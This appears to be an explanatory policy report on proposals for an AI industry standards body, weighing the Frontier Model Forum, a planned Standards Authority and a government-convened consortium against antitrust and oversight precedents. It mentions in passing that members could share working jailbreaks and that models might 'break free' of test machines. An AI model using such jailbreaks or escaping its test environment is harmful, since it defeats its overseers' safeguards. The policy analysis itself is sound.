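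The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them. Brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could from its first day block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

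Fortune (2026) wrote that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body. But other industries have similar arrangements. American electricity companies formed a voluntary reliability council after a blackout in 1965. After a bigger one in 2003, Congress authorised compulsory standards under a federal energy regulator, and the council's successor can now fine utilities. An AI body could develop the same way, although Congress would have to choose or create a regulator for it.

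Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that the White House was considering a FINRA-style body within days of Hassabis's proposal. The plan then stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report by 李 that relays The Information's account, attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

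By late September the three companies were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's deployment
- writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
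- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the government, but some members thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted further tests. If the Authority ran its own tests, labs might have to give two bodies access to the same unreleased model in the same few weeks. The Authority could avoid much of this duplication by checking other testers' methods and leaving the testing to them.

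The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). 李 also lists Beth Barnes, who founded METR, among possible scientific advisers. Few people know more about testing these models, but if the Authority set qualifications for auditors, she would be helping to write standards for METR and would need to stay out of some decisions.

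According to the same account, the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. They could come under the standards later if their models crossed a capability threshold that the Authority would define. These companies would avoid the cost and delay of testing, but they might later face rules that their competitors had written without them.

The cost of a standard can also hurt small companies more than large ones. An audit that costs $5 million, to take an invented figure, would use a quarter of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Labs could reduce this burden by testing only the most capable models and making the tests free to use.

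Companies have abused standards bodies in this way before. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against a competing plastic product. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to such conduct. Hassabis proposed a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, according to SiliconANGLE. Such a board would help prevent this kind of abuse, provided the three founders couldn't outvote or replace those members.

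The September reports, still the latest detailed public account of the plan, gave a launch target of the end of 2026 or early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out the new body's enforcement powers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the body would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create organisations to show that they are responding to a concern.

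### A forum, an authority or a government consortium

The government could also convene the companies itself, as it has already done informally. In August the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures, and lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). A permanent consortium would need published rules on who could join and what members had to contribute, even if much of their work stayed secret.

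| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | Government-convened consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Six large US companies; no SpaceXAI or start-ups | Three founders; rules for others undecided | Anyone the government invites, or whom Congress requires to join |
| Enforcement | Members' agreement with each other | Not yet set out | Whatever powers Congress grants |
| Secrecy | Members see the warnings and the public sees summaries | Undecided; testing would require access to unreleased models | Can protect classified material, but the public may learn little |
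| Classified threat information | Only what agencies choose to pass on | No known arrangement | Available to members' staff with security clearances |

The Forum is the easiest place to exchange warnings, because its members already have an agreement and have used it. It would be a poor place to decide whether a member's model is safe to release, since its board consists of the members' representatives. The Authority might do that job better if independent people ran it, but it could force a lab to take part or follow a decision only through contracts the lab had chosen to sign.

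An agreement among three companies would also lack the government supervision that FINRA has. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can review its punishments, and courts have sometimes let this kind of supervision take the place of antitrust law. Without it, the Authority's founders would face antitrust law directly. A common test or a form for reporting incidents should cause them little legal trouble. A rule barring members from releasing a model that fails the test would be much riskier, and they would probably want the 2026 bill's protection before adopting it.

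A government consortium could get antitrust protection without a new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor "voluntary agreements" between competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It hasn't publicly used it for AI, and a joint slow-down is an unlikely first use given the administration's "moat-digging" remark.

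Depending on the government has drawbacks too. Several of the labs sell AI to it, so they may be reluctant to refuse its requests or tell it about embarrassing failures. Its policy can also change with its leaders, which could close a pool that exists only at the White House's invitation. In September, President Trump called existential fears about AI "a hoax" while two of the largest labs were asking for restraint.

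All three kinds of organisation have to decide whom to exclude, and antitrust law gives them a reason to do so carefully. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their telephone links to two outside brokers without giving the brokers an explanation or a hearing. An AI pool should therefore publish its entry requirements, give reasons when it refuses a company and let the company appeal.

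The pool could also offer different levels of membership. Any developer of a capable model, including a start-up, could receive general warnings such as "check whether your test machines can reach the internet". Companies that met a minimum security standard would also get working jailbreaks, and only staff with clearances would get classified information. Chinese developers could receive the general warnings at little risk, because many of these warnings would soon become public anyway.

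Governments can do several things that the labs can't. Intelligence agencies may know that a foreign service is trying to break into a particular data centre, and only the government can share that information with companies and clear their employees to read it. Governments can also make cooperation compulsory. Just Security recounts that American officials put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. An industry body would have needed Anthropic's consent for such a restriction. Only legislation can both protect the labs from private antitrust suits and require a company like SpaceXAI, which belongs to neither the Forum nor the group planning the Authority, to follow the same rules.
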